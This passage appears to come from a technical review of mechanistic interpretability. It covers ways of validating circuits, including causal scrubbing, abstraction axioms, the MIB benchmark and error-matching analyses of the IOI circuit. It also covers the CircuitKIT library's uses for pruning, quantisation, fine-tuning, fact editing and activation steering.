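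Each test is stricter than the other in some respects. Interchange accuracy compares outputs input by input, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. Causal scrubbing can give a component different activations on different paths, so it mixes more inputs than ordinary patching can. This exposes some mistakes about which later components use which information.

### Requiring every step to match

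One way to catch invented steps is to learn or specify the translation τ and use it at every node. *A Comparison of Causal Scrubbing* describes this as a locally consistent abstraction. For each interpretation node X, matched to the network component c(X),

f_X(τ(parents)) = τ(f_c(X)(parents))

Here f computes a node's value from its parents. Taking one step in the network and then translating the result must give the same value as translating first and then taking one step in the interpretation. Because this test checks only one step at a time, it can miss redundancy. If a network averages the results of two copies of a circuit, an explanation that includes only one copy can pass, while the tests that follow an intervention through to the output would reject it.

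In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (ICML 2025), Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues combined both kinds of check in a set of axioms. They took the idea from abstract interpretation, which analyses programs by tracking properties of values instead of the values themselves. The axioms require the explanation's intermediate results to approximately match the network's, both when the explanation is run from the beginning and when a step is tested on its own. Replacing the network's own activation with a result from the explanation, translated back into an activation, must also preserve the network's output.

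The axioms were applied to an existing explanation of modular addition and to a new one for a transformer that solves 2-SAT problems, which ask whether a list of either-or conditions can all be true at once. The axioms demand more than matching final answers, since a network that reaches the right answer by a different route should fail. However, they require someone to supply translations in both directions for each step, whereas causal scrubbing needs only the interpretation and the map.

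### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

All of these tests are easier to apply to a small circuit with clear parts. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models to contain such circuits. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

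The team trained the models on Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quote to close a string, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss at or below a target, usually 0.15. Each node was a single neuron or a single channel of attention or of the residual stream, much finer than an attention head. They mean-ablated every node outside the set, using averages over the training data. At the same loss, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those from a dense model of similar overall ability.

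To check that the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient, Gao and colleagues also ablated the circuit and left the rest of the network intact. Performance became much worse, which rules out the possibility that the rest of the network could do the task just as well. A test of sufficiency alone would not rule this out.

The team then interpreted three circuits by hand, spending about one researcher-day on each. The circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron detects an opening quote of either type, and a second is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron as a key and the second as a value, so it finds the opening quote and copies its type to the end of the string.

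Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It measures nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause the model to treat a nested list as flat, and the unpruned model did make this mistake. They also got it to close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in an earlier comment. The dilution attack also worked on dense models of similar ability.

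These predictions are more convincing than the circuit's small size, because the team derived a new failure from the explanation and then observed it in the full model. But the team chose the three tasks because they seemed simple. They also removed some leftover nodes by hand and, in a few cases, combined redundant nodes and rescaled them. The third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, was only partly readable.

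The main obstacle to using the approach more widely is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues therefore also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model and carried the change across, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quote where it should have written a double one. They describe this work as preliminary.

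The team acknowledges that mean ablation is an imperfect measure of faithfulness and that full confidence would require "some variant of causal scrubbing". Their pruning test shows that the chosen nodes are enough to do the task, but it doesn't change those nodes' activations, so it would give the same score if every label were wrong. The team checked the labels in separate patching experiments. A scrub of the string circuit would replace the quote-type neuron's activation with its value from any other program that opens a string with the same type of quote. It would make every other swap that the labels permit in the same run, then check whether the model still closes the string correctly.

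## Scoring circuits on a common benchmark: MIB

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation someone has already written. Some programs instead search for circuits automatically, given a task and pairs of prompts. They return a list of edges without explaining what the edges do, and two programs often return different lists for the same task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare such programs on the same models, prompts and scores.

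### How programs find circuits

ACDC, the method of Conmy and colleagues, starts with the whole computation graph and tries to remove one edge at a time. To remove an edge, it replaces what the edge carries with the value from a second prompt, such as an IOI sentence with three different names. It then compares the new output probabilities with the full model's, using the KL divergence

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p · log(p / q)

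This is zero when two distributions match and grows as they diverge. If C is the current circuit, ACDC permanently removes edge e when

KL(p_model ‖ p_{C without e}) − KL(p_model ‖ p_C) < τ

A larger threshold τ gives a smaller circuit that matches the model less closely.

The order in which ACDC tries to remove edges can affect which circuit it finds. Suppose two edges carry the same information to a Name Mover Head, and either one is enough. ACDC removes the first one it tries and then has to keep the other. Trying them in the opposite order would give a different circuit that works just as well.

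ACDC is also slow, because it needs a separate run for every edge it considers, which means about 32,000 runs for GPT-2 small. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that extracting circuits from five models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, took about 736 GPU-hours.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids this by estimating the effect of patching every edge at once. Let a_u be the output of component u on the original prompt, a′_u its output on the second prompt, and m the logit difference. The score of the edge from u to a later component v is

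score(u→v) = (a_u − a′_u)ᵀ · ∂m/∂a_v

The first factor is the change that patching would make to the edge. The second is the gradient of m with respect to v's input on the original prompt, which measures how sensitive m is to that change. Their product estimates how far m would fall. Computing the estimates for all the edges takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass.

The estimate can be badly wrong when the gradient changes between the two activations. Suppose the activation is a single number, 4 on the original prompt and 0 on the second, and m equals this number up to 2 but stays at 2 above that. Patching would lower m from 2 to 0, but the gradient at 4 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

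EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over Z steps between the two prompts:

score_IG(u→v) = (a_u − a′_u)ᵀ · (1/Z) Σ_{k=1..Z} [∂m/∂a_v at step k]

In the example, the five steps are at activations of 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4, where the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average gradient is 0.4, so the score is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, much closer to the true effect of 2.

EAP-IG has two common versions. EAP-IG-inputs takes these steps only in the vectors that enter the first layer, and the network computes everything after them. EAP-IG-activations takes the steps separately at each layer, so the compute it needs also grows with the number of layers.

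Researchers usually build a circuit by keeping the highest-scoring edges. But EAP and EAP-IG score each edge separately, so the top edges may not connect. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared EAP-IG with ACDC on a copying task at equal circuit sizes. In the larger models, EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC's recovered 79–99%.

### Faithfulness and the two circuit scores

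Wang and colleagues reported the IOI circuit's logit difference as a share of the full model's. MIB also subtracts what is left when every component is ablated, which gives the normalised faithfulness

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where N is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit. Suppose the average logit difference is 3.6 for the full model, −0.4 for the empty circuit and 2.6 for the circuit under test. The faithfulness is then (2.6 + 0.4) / (3.6 + 0.4) = 0.75. A second circuit that leaves out the Negative Name Movers might have a logit difference of 4.6 and a faithfulness of 1.25. It does the task better than the full model, but its score is just as far from the model's as that of the first circuit.

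Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers had used faithfulness for two different purposes, to find the parts that help with a task and to find all the parts that affect it. They therefore defined two scores. If C_k is a method's circuit when it may keep a share k of the edges, then

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when circuits do the task well. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is zero when circuits of every size match the full model's average logit difference. In the example, both circuits add 0.25 to CMD, but the second adds more to CPR. CMD is the more relevant score for explaining how a model works.

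In practice, the benchmark measures f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and joins the points with straight lines. Random circuits therefore get a CMD of about 0.75, since their faithfulness is near zero even with half of the edges and then rises to 1 with all of them.

The averaging also gives small circuits very little weight. A method whose circuits were useless with up to 5% of the edges and perfect from 10% upwards would have a CMD of about 0.07, close to the best scores on some of MIB's tasks. In GPT-2 small, 10% of the edges is about 3,200, far too many for a person to interpret. A very good CMD therefore doesn't show that a method can find a circuit small enough to understand.

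### Tasks, models and rankings

MIB covers IOI, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and grade-school science questions from the easy and hard sets of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). Researchers had already studied the first two tasks extensively, so Mueller and colleagues added the other two to test methods on less familiar tasks as well.

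The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The team scored circuits only where a model could do the task reasonably well. GPT-2 small, for instance, gives the right letter for only 6% of the colour questions, so it has no successful behaviour to explain.

Every prompt has a fixed partner for patching, which partly determines what the circuit has to explain. For IOI, the partner replaces the second mention of the repeated name with a third name, so the circuit has to account for how the model uses the repetition. MIB also has a public leaderboard for new methods and a private test set with IOI names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

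The table gives some of the CMD scores, where lower is better. A dash means the method took too long or needed too much memory.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | IOI, Gemma | IOI, Llama | Hard ARC, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Patching each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
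| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Learned mask on edges (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | – |
| Attribution patching on nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

EAP-IG-inputs had the best average on both scores. Mueller and colleagues did not test ACDC, so we can't tell from the ranking whether its slower search is worth the extra time. EAP-IG-inputs did about as well on the private IOI examples as on the public ones, so its circuits aren't specific to particular names.

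Patching every edge individually did poorly on Qwen, although in theory it should give the most accurate scores because it measures each effect instead of estimating it. This may be partly because the method is slow, so the team had to use fewer examples for it. More fundamentally, the effects of removing two edges separately may not predict the effect of removing both.

CPR can be misleading as a measure of explanation. On IOI in Gemma, EAP-IG-inputs had the highest value, 3.20, which means that, averaged over the circuit sizes, its circuits favored the right name more than three times as strongly as the full model did. A high CPR is useful for finding components that support the right answer, but these circuits leave out much of what works against that answer in the full model.

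Later entries improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes an entry that learned a mask starting from EAP-IG scores, then combined the result with three EAP-based methods. The entrants report that the combination had the best overall CPR and CMD on the leaderboard.

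### A model with a known circuit

For an ordinary language model, nobody has a complete list of the correct edges. InterpBench, an earlier benchmark, avoids this problem by using models trained to contain circuits that its designers specified in advance. Mueller and colleagues used the same approach to train a small transformer, with six layers and four heads per layer, that solves IOI with a simplified version of the circuit found by hand.

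They could then measure how often a method scores a true circuit edge above an edge outside the circuit. The usual measure, AUROC, is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. EAP-IG-activations scored 0.81, EAP 0.73 and EAP-IG-inputs 0.71. Patching each edge scored only 0.28, although it had the best CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small.

A method can therefore reproduce a model's logit difference without identifying the right edges. Comparison with the known circuit also reveals missing edges, which CMD can fail to detect when other edges compensate for them. But the test uses a single small model with a circuit that people designed, and circuits that arise in ordinary training may be messier, so it would be risky to choose a method for Llama from this test alone.

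### Finding one variable

In the second track of MIB, a researcher proposes a variable that the model might use as a step in its computation, and a method has to find where an activation stores it. Mueller and colleagues then test that location with interchange interventions.

For example, a model might add 17 and 25 by carrying a one, while 30 + 47 needs no carry. If a method has correctly located the carry variable in the model's activations, copying that part from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. No method did better than chance in Gemma, and the best result in any layer of Llama was 65%. The models may not use a carry at all, or they may store it in a form that these methods can't find.

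The results were better for multiple-choice questions, where the proposed variable was the position of the right answer. On the easy ARC questions, Llama behaved as predicted in up to 84% of interventions using distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions in activation space by training on the proposed variable. Choosing among the activation's ordinary coordinates reached 82%, while choosing among sparse autoencoder features reached 67%, less than the 72% from swapping the entire vector.

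Across the benchmark, sparse autoencoder features were no better than ordinary coordinates. This is a reason for caution about tools that depend on learned features, although MIB did not test the transcoders that circuit-tracer uses. The result is also only weak evidence about Arora and colleagues' circuits of plain neurons, because they use the activations inside MLP layers, whereas MIB uses coordinates of the residual stream for most of its tasks.

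Neither track scores a full explanation. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks test whether a method can locate a circuit but rarely test whether anyone can explain the circuit's components. The paper introduces a benchmark for explaining circuit components, built on InterpBench.

### The same circuits under different tests

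MIB fixes one ablation method for its final scores. Seth and colleagues cite a finding by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) that changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. Measurements by Zhang and colleagues on IOI in GPT-2 small show how this can happen. Optimal ablation, in the last column, replaces each excluded activation with a constant trained to keep the output close to the full model's.

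| Circuit | Size | Mean ablation | Resample ablation | Optimal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made by hand | 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning, a learned mask | 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

Under mean ablation, the Edge Pruning circuits are the furthest from 1 and the hand-made circuit is the second closest. Under resample ablation, the Edge Pruning circuits are the closest and the hand-made circuit is the furthest. The circuits also differ enormously in size, so even the scores within a single column don't compare the methods fairly.

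The choice of ablation also matters during the search. When Mueller and colleagues ran EAP with mean ablation and tested the resulting IOI circuits for GPT-2 with their usual patches, the CMD was 0.29. Using the same kind of patch for both steps reduced it to 0.03.

Researchers also differ in what they count as part of a circuit. If a method selects a single edge from a head, a strict test keeps only that edge, while a more lenient one keeps everything the head sends to later components, including edges the method rejected. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that the lenient test could raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A paper that publishes a list of edges should therefore use the strict test.

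### Turning the claim into hypothesis tests

A faithfulness of 0.95 doesn't say whether the remaining difference is a sampling accident. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues addressed this in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). According to Zhang and colleagues, they developed statistical tests for three claims:

- the circuit preserves the model's behaviour;
- the behaviour is located in the circuit, so removing the circuit should remove it;
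- the circuit is minimal, with no unnecessary edges.

A simple test of the first claim could count how often the circuit has a larger logit difference than the full model. If neither tends to be larger, this should happen on about 500 of 1,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 16. A count of 560 would be nearly four standard deviations above the expected count, which is strong evidence that the circuit differs systematically from the model.

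With enough prompts, however, a test like this will detect even a trivial difference, so researchers still have to decide how large a difference they can accept. They also have to choose the prompts, and a test on a sample cannot give the guarantee over a continuous region of inputs that certification methods aim for.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites Shi and colleagues among the evidence that many published circuits fail when required to be both sufficient and necessary. Consistent with this, the hand-made IOI circuit does well on average but fails on particular subsets of its heads.

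### Different edges, one mechanism

If two searches return different circuits, the model might have two mechanisms, or each search might have found only part of the same one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this with a copying task, in which the model reads a sequence of random words, then the start of the same sequence again, and should continue it. The team sorted the words into four bands by how common they were in the training data and added a control set that mixed the bands.

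They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. Circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, as expected if the model copies rare and common words differently, but the difference was tiny. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared on average 38.5% of their combined edges, and two from different bands shared 36.6%.

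The team then took the edges that appeared for only one band and added them to the core common to all five conditions. If these edges did something special for rare words, they should have helped mainly with rare words. The team measured

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

A value of 1 means the edges help equally everywhere. The results ranged from 0.81 in the smallest model to 0.97 in the largest. Only 1–2% of the band-specific edges appeared in all three searches for their band, so most of them seem to be artifacts of the search. Edges shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.

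A method that finds no difference might be too insensitive to detect one. To check, the team trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. In six models that used different components for the two rules, the same procedure correctly found differences in both structure and function. This makes the negative result much more convincing, although the procedure could still miss differences within a component or between token positions.

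Researchers should therefore run each circuit on the other's inputs before inferring separate mechanisms from two edge lists. Repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select is also better than publishing the result of a single run.

### Do circuits reproduce the model's mistakes?

A circuit that explains a model's behaviour should give the same answer as the model even when the model is wrong. Zhang and colleagues measured this agreement separately for prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong. When the model was wrong, the circuit counted as agreeing only if it chose the same wrong answer from a fixed set of candidates.

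On IOI, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on only 884 of 100,000 prompts, so an average over all the prompts barely reflects these errors.

| Circuit | Right answers matched, mean ablation | Errors matched, mean ablation | Right answers matched, resample ablation | Errors matched, resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made by hand | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
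| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

With only two candidate names, random guessing would match half of the model's errors. Most of these circuits match far fewer because they choose the right name even when the model doesn't. All three automatic methods searched for circuits whose output probabilities matched the full model's, whether or not its answer was right, so the mismatch didn't come from searching for right answers.

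The problem also occurs when errors are common. On the hard ARC questions, Gemma was wrong on 38.4% of the examples that Zhang and colleagues used to search for circuits. A circuit with 1% of the edges matched 80.3% of the model's right answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones. The circuits for this task had a CPR of 1.00 and a CMD of 0.05, so MIB's scores would have shown little sign of the problem.

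Giving errors more weight helped only partly. When the team gave errors half of the total weight in an ACDC search on IOI, the share of errors reproduced rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

One possible explanation is that the model's top two candidates tend to have similar logits when it makes an error, so even a small discrepancy between the circuit and the model could change the answer. To control for this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a prompt that the model answered correctly, matching the gap between the top two candidates to within 0.1 logits.

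On IOI, the gap between right answers and errors remained for every circuit and ablation method. Under mean ablation, the hand-made circuit matched 94.9% of the paired right answers but 14.8% of the errors. For EAP-IG, the gap fell from 57 to 40 percentage points, so close calls explained part of the original gap.

They explained more of the gap on ARC. On the hard questions, a Llama circuit with 2% of the edges matched 80.0% of all right answers but only 46.7% of the paired ones, compared with 54.9% of the errors. In Gemma, however, circuits with 5% to 20% of the edges still had gaps of 15 to 21 points on the easy questions. The control was less informative for subtraction because the team found partners for only 20 of the 56 errors.

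The gap also disappeared in one case without any pairing. In the docstring task, a four-layer model predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function, choosing from 14 names and getting it wrong about 35% of the time. Under resample ablation, the EAP-IG circuit matched 66.3% of the model's right answers and the same share of its wrong ones. Under mean ablation, it matched slightly more of the wrong answers (69.4%) than the right ones (65.6%). Under optimal ablation, however, the gap returned, and the circuit's match rate was 30 percentage points higher on right answers.

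A small gap isn't always a good result. For the hand-made docstring circuit, switching from mean to resample ablation reduced the gap from 41 to 8 points, mainly because agreement on right answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%. Researchers therefore need to report both percentages used to calculate the gap.

### The missing parts of the IOI circuit

Zhang and colleagues then tried to repair the hand-made IOI circuit. They searched 3,574 combinations of an attention head and a token position outside the circuit for a small set that would reproduce more of the model's errors without making correct answers wrong. They selected 63 combinations and tested them on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong.

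| Circuit | Errors matched | Right answers matched |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.2% | 99.3% |
| With the 63 additions | 75.1% | 98.9% |
| Original, with a constant shift towards the repeated name | 20.4% | 98.9% |
| With similar random additions | 17.3–41.3% | not given |

A circuit could reproduce more of the model's errors simply by favouring the wrong name more often. The constant shift controls for this. For the same loss of right answers, it reproduced far fewer errors than the additions did, so the additions evidently carry information about which prompts the model will get wrong.

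The extended circuit matched 137 more errors but 106 fewer right answers, a net gain of 31 prompts out of 26,000, so overall accuracy would hardly have shown the improvement. In a further check on 5,200 prompts, the circuit lost 0.85 percentage points on right answers, more than the half-point the team had wanted to allow.

Patching showed that the missing heads produce errors in two ways. One starts with the object in the sentence. Given "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", GPT-2 small prefers "Courtney". The missing heads pass on information from the word "bone", which changes how the S-Inhibition Heads respond to the repeated name. As a result, the Name Movers attend more to "Courtney" and copy it.

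The altered signal from the S-Inhibition Heads was enough to reproduce 120 of the 137 errors in the original circuit. Replacing what the added heads read from the object with information from the word "snack" restored the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When the team held the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared, so much of the object's influence passes through these heads. The team doesn't know which property of the object causes the errors.

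The other route starts at the correct name. Five heads in the first layer change how the model represents this name, which makes the Name Movers less likely to retrieve it and the Negative Name Movers more likely to suppress it. Changing only the keys at that name reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. With all 63 additions, the circuit still gave the correct name on 56 of the 225 prompts where GPT-2 small gave the wrong one.

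## Using circuits to change behaviour: CircuitKIT

Zhang and colleagues changed what the missing IOI heads read from the word "bone" to test an explanation, so they only needed the answers to change as predicted on the prompts they were studying. A change meant to control a model must also work on new prompts, leave the model's other abilities intact and outperform simpler methods, such as asking the model to behave differently.

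Successful control doesn't confirm an explanation either. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) studied vectors that change a model's answer when researchers add them to its activations. If such a vector made the model carry out the intended task, its effect should move to the newly correct label when the prompt reassigns the output labels. But part of the effect stayed with the original label, so some of the vector's success came from promoting a particular output, which reveals little about how the model normally chooses that output.

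Researchers can still use the same intervention for both purposes. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) describes steering a model at the attention heads that a circuit search selected. Its reasoning is that directions that identify a real circuit should also change the behaviour predictably.

### One record for many programs

CircuitKIT, which Seth and colleagues released in July 2026, provides a shared format for programs that find circuits, test them and apply them. These programs usually come from different papers, each with its own code and file format. Connecting each of six discovery methods directly to each of six tests and seven applications would take 78 converters. With a shared format, 19 are enough, one for each program.

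The shared record, CircuitScores, contains the task, the model, the discovery method and its settings, and an importance score for each component. The components can be whole heads and MLP layers, or individual neurons and the separate numbers that make up a head's output. A researcher can reload a saved record and prune the model by 10%, 30% or 50% without searching for the circuit again. The record has no description of what each component does, so most of the applications use a circuit only as a ranking of components.

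CircuitKIT includes thirteen discovery methods. Its developers, at the company Lexsi Labs, tested six of them on several model families and the other seven only on IOI in GPT-2. The source-available licence lets anyone read the code and use it for research, education or auditing, but commercial use requires a separate licence. The terms also forbid using CircuitKIT to weaken the safety behaviour of deployed models.

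### Making the second prompt

Most discovery methods need each prompt to be paired with another prompt that has a different answer. Researchers have already written these pairs for IOI, but writing them for a new task can take longer than running the search.

CircuitKIT builds the pairs from a table of data. If the table has columns for countries and capitals, the user can write the template "The capital of {country} is" and specify which columns supply the original and the altered prompt. The library fills in the template from each row and, by default, drops pairs whose prompts differ in length. EAP subtracts the two prompts' activations position by position, so an extra token would make it compare unrelated words.

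If the user has only the original prompts, the library can try to generate partners. It might replace a name with another of the same type, swap a word for one with the same part of speech, or reverse who did what to whom. It can also paraphrase a prompt or add an irrelevant sentence, but these changes don't change the answer, so they are useful only for testing a finished circuit. Before a search, the library checks, among other things, whether the model usually answers correctly, then rates the dataset green, yellow or red.

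These automatic edits depend on recognisable grammar, so they may leave some prompts unchanged. Seth and colleagues have not yet confirmed that the generated pairs give meaningful results on datasets such as TruthfulQA. Two of the discovery methods avoid the problem by using only original prompts. One of them, IBCircuit, learns which components to keep by rewarding both good performance and a small circuit.

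### Tests that disagree

CircuitKIT reports six diagnostics for a circuit:

- how well it works when activations outside it come from the second prompt;
- how well it works when the library ablates everything outside it;
- whether searches on different samples return similar components;
- whether its score survives changes to the wording;
- whether it beats random circuits and circuits chosen by weight size;
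- whether it also works on a related task.

The first two can give very different results. Seth and colleagues ran EAP-IG on two tasks, IOI and comparing years, in six models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The patching scores were all between 0.91 and 1, where 1 means full recovery of the model's performance. When they zero-ablated everything outside the circuits, the scores ranged from 0.24 to 1.

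These circuits are also very large. The one for Llama-3.2-1B kept 371 of 528 heads and MLP layers (70%), which makes a high patching score less impressive. Circuits from repeated searches shared 80–92% of their combined components, which is good, though two random selections of 70% would share about 54%.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, CD-T scored 0.89 with patching and 1 with ablation, yet its top 15 components included 12 MLP layers and none of the 15 heads that the team took from the hand-made circuit. This may not be a mistake, since the hand-made account never explained the MLP layers. But two circuits that both score well can evidently lead a researcher to intervene on very different components.

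### Pruning a model with a circuit

Seth and colleagues tested three of the library's seven applications: pruning, quantisation and selective fine-tuning. All three studies use a single random seed and reuse runs from the team's larger audit, which was then under review.

CircuitKIT's pruning experiment removed 30% of the attention heads and MLP blocks from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It measured accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is higher when a model predicts the text less well. Before pruning, the model answered 75.5% of the BoolQ questions correctly and had a perplexity of 11.

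| How the team ranked components | Share of accuracy kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor, a standard gradient-based estimate | 102.7% | 94 |
| IBCircuit | 98.6% | 156 |
| EAP-GP, a variant of EAP-IG | 92.7% | 56 |
| EAP | 86.6% | 90 |
| EAP-IG | 57.1% | 36 |
| Random | 51.9% | 340,000 |
| CD-T | 50.2% | 1,407 |
| Weight size | 50.1% | 3,335 |

The best circuit method did nearly as well as the Taylor baseline, but the others varied widely. About 62% of the answers in BoolQ's validation set are "yes", so a model that always output "yes" would keep about 82% of the original accuracy, and one that always output "no" would keep 50%. By this standard, EAP was only slightly useful, and CD-T did no better than a model that always output "no".

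The side effects were also severe. With IBCircuit, the model still answered nearly as many BoolQ questions correctly, but its perplexity was 14 times as high. EAP-IG damaged general language modelling the least, but it badly damaged performance on the task whose circuit it was supposed to preserve.

A circuit's patching score was a poor guide to how well the pruned model would work. Across ten ranking methods, higher patching scores went with lower accuracy after pruning (rank correlation −0.78). The relationship changed direction on other tasks in the team's audit, so this result doesn't show that faithful circuits are generally bad for pruning. Someone who wants to prune a model should therefore measure the pruned model's performance directly.

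### Quantisation and selective fine-tuning

Quantisation makes a model smaller by storing its numbers less precisely. CircuitKIT uses a circuit to decide which parts should keep their full precision. Seth and colleagues stored most weights with three bits and compared nine ways of choosing the protected parts on two models. The accuracy kept correlated with ablation scores (0.73, p = 0.031) but had no clear relationship with patching scores (0.23).

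The second correlation is plausible, because rounding errors may resemble ablation more than activations from another prompt. But with nine data points and several correlations tested, it could easily be a coincidence. The team reports no accuracy figures for the individual methods in this study, only that circuit-guided choices did not do significantly worse than treating all parts alike.

In selective fine-tuning, the user trains only the parameters that the circuit marks as important. The team trained 30% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's parameters, selected this way, on 500 BoolQ questions and compared this with training a random 30% and with training the whole model.

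| Parameters trained | BoolQ accuracy | Perplexity afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen with IBCircuit | 69.7% | 12.1 |
| Random selection | 66.7% | 11.7 |
| All | 67.7% | 14.2 |

The three-point advantage over random selection amounts to nine of the 300 test questions. Across all 16 combinations of ranking method and model in the audit, circuit-guided selection averaged 0.1 points worse than random selection. Training fewer parameters did less damage to general language modelling than training all of them, which raised perplexity to between 14 and 22 in different runs. But random selection limited the damage about as well, so the circuit was not responsible for this benefit.

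The overall gain from fine-tuning is hard to interpret too. Without fine-tuning, the model scored 41.3% in this study and 75.5% in the pruning study, because the two used different test procedures. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to format answers.

Seth and colleagues attribute the different results to how each application uses the ranking. Pruning removes a component completely, so one bad choice can do a lot of harm, whereas quantisation leaves every component in place. In fine-tuning, limiting the number of trainable parameters seems to matter more than choosing which ones to train. This explanation is reasonable, but they would need to test more models and seeds to confirm it.

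### Editing a stored fact

CircuitKIT also provides methods for editing facts, including ROME, which changes one at a time. ROME treats a weight matrix W in an MLP layer as a store that turns a key, such as the vector for "the Eiffel Tower", into a value that carries information about it. To make the key k* produce a new value v*, ROME changes the matrix to

W′ = W + (v* − W k*) uᵀ / (uᵀ k*), where u = C⁻¹ k*

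Multiplying W′ by k* gives v*, as intended. For any other key k, the output changes in proportion to uᵀk. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and using it to calculate u keeps the change small for common keys. The original work estimated C from about 100,000 Wikipedia samples. CircuitKIT's built-in sample is only large enough to check that the code runs, so a user who wants a good edit has to supply more text.

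The library restricts the edit to MLP layers in the circuit and can choose one automatically. This might reduce side effects, but Seth and colleagues don't test whether it gives better edits than choosing a layer another way.

### Steering with an added vector

Activation steering changes behaviour without changing the weights. While the model runs, the user adds a scaled vector to an activation:

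h′ = h + αw

Here h is the original activation, w is a direction associated with a concept, and α sets the strength. A common way to find w, called difference-in-means, is to average the activations on texts that contain the concept and subtract the average on texts that don't. If these averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the difference is (2, 0), and scaling it to length 1 gives w = (1, 0). With α = 4, an activation of (0, 2) becomes (4, 2). A negative α pushes the model away from the concept.

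CircuitKIT calculates a separate vector for each high-scoring head and adds them all. Seth and colleagues describe this method but do not test it. Other researchers have compared steering with simpler ways to control a model, mostly without using circuits.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering methods with 500 concepts on the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2. The model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answer. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them made it zero. For each method and concept, the team chose the steering strength that scored best on five instructions and tested it on five others.

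They also tested how well most of the methods detect whether a text contains the concept. The detection score below is the AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, fine-tuned changes to activations | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA, small fine-tuned additions to the weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
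| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

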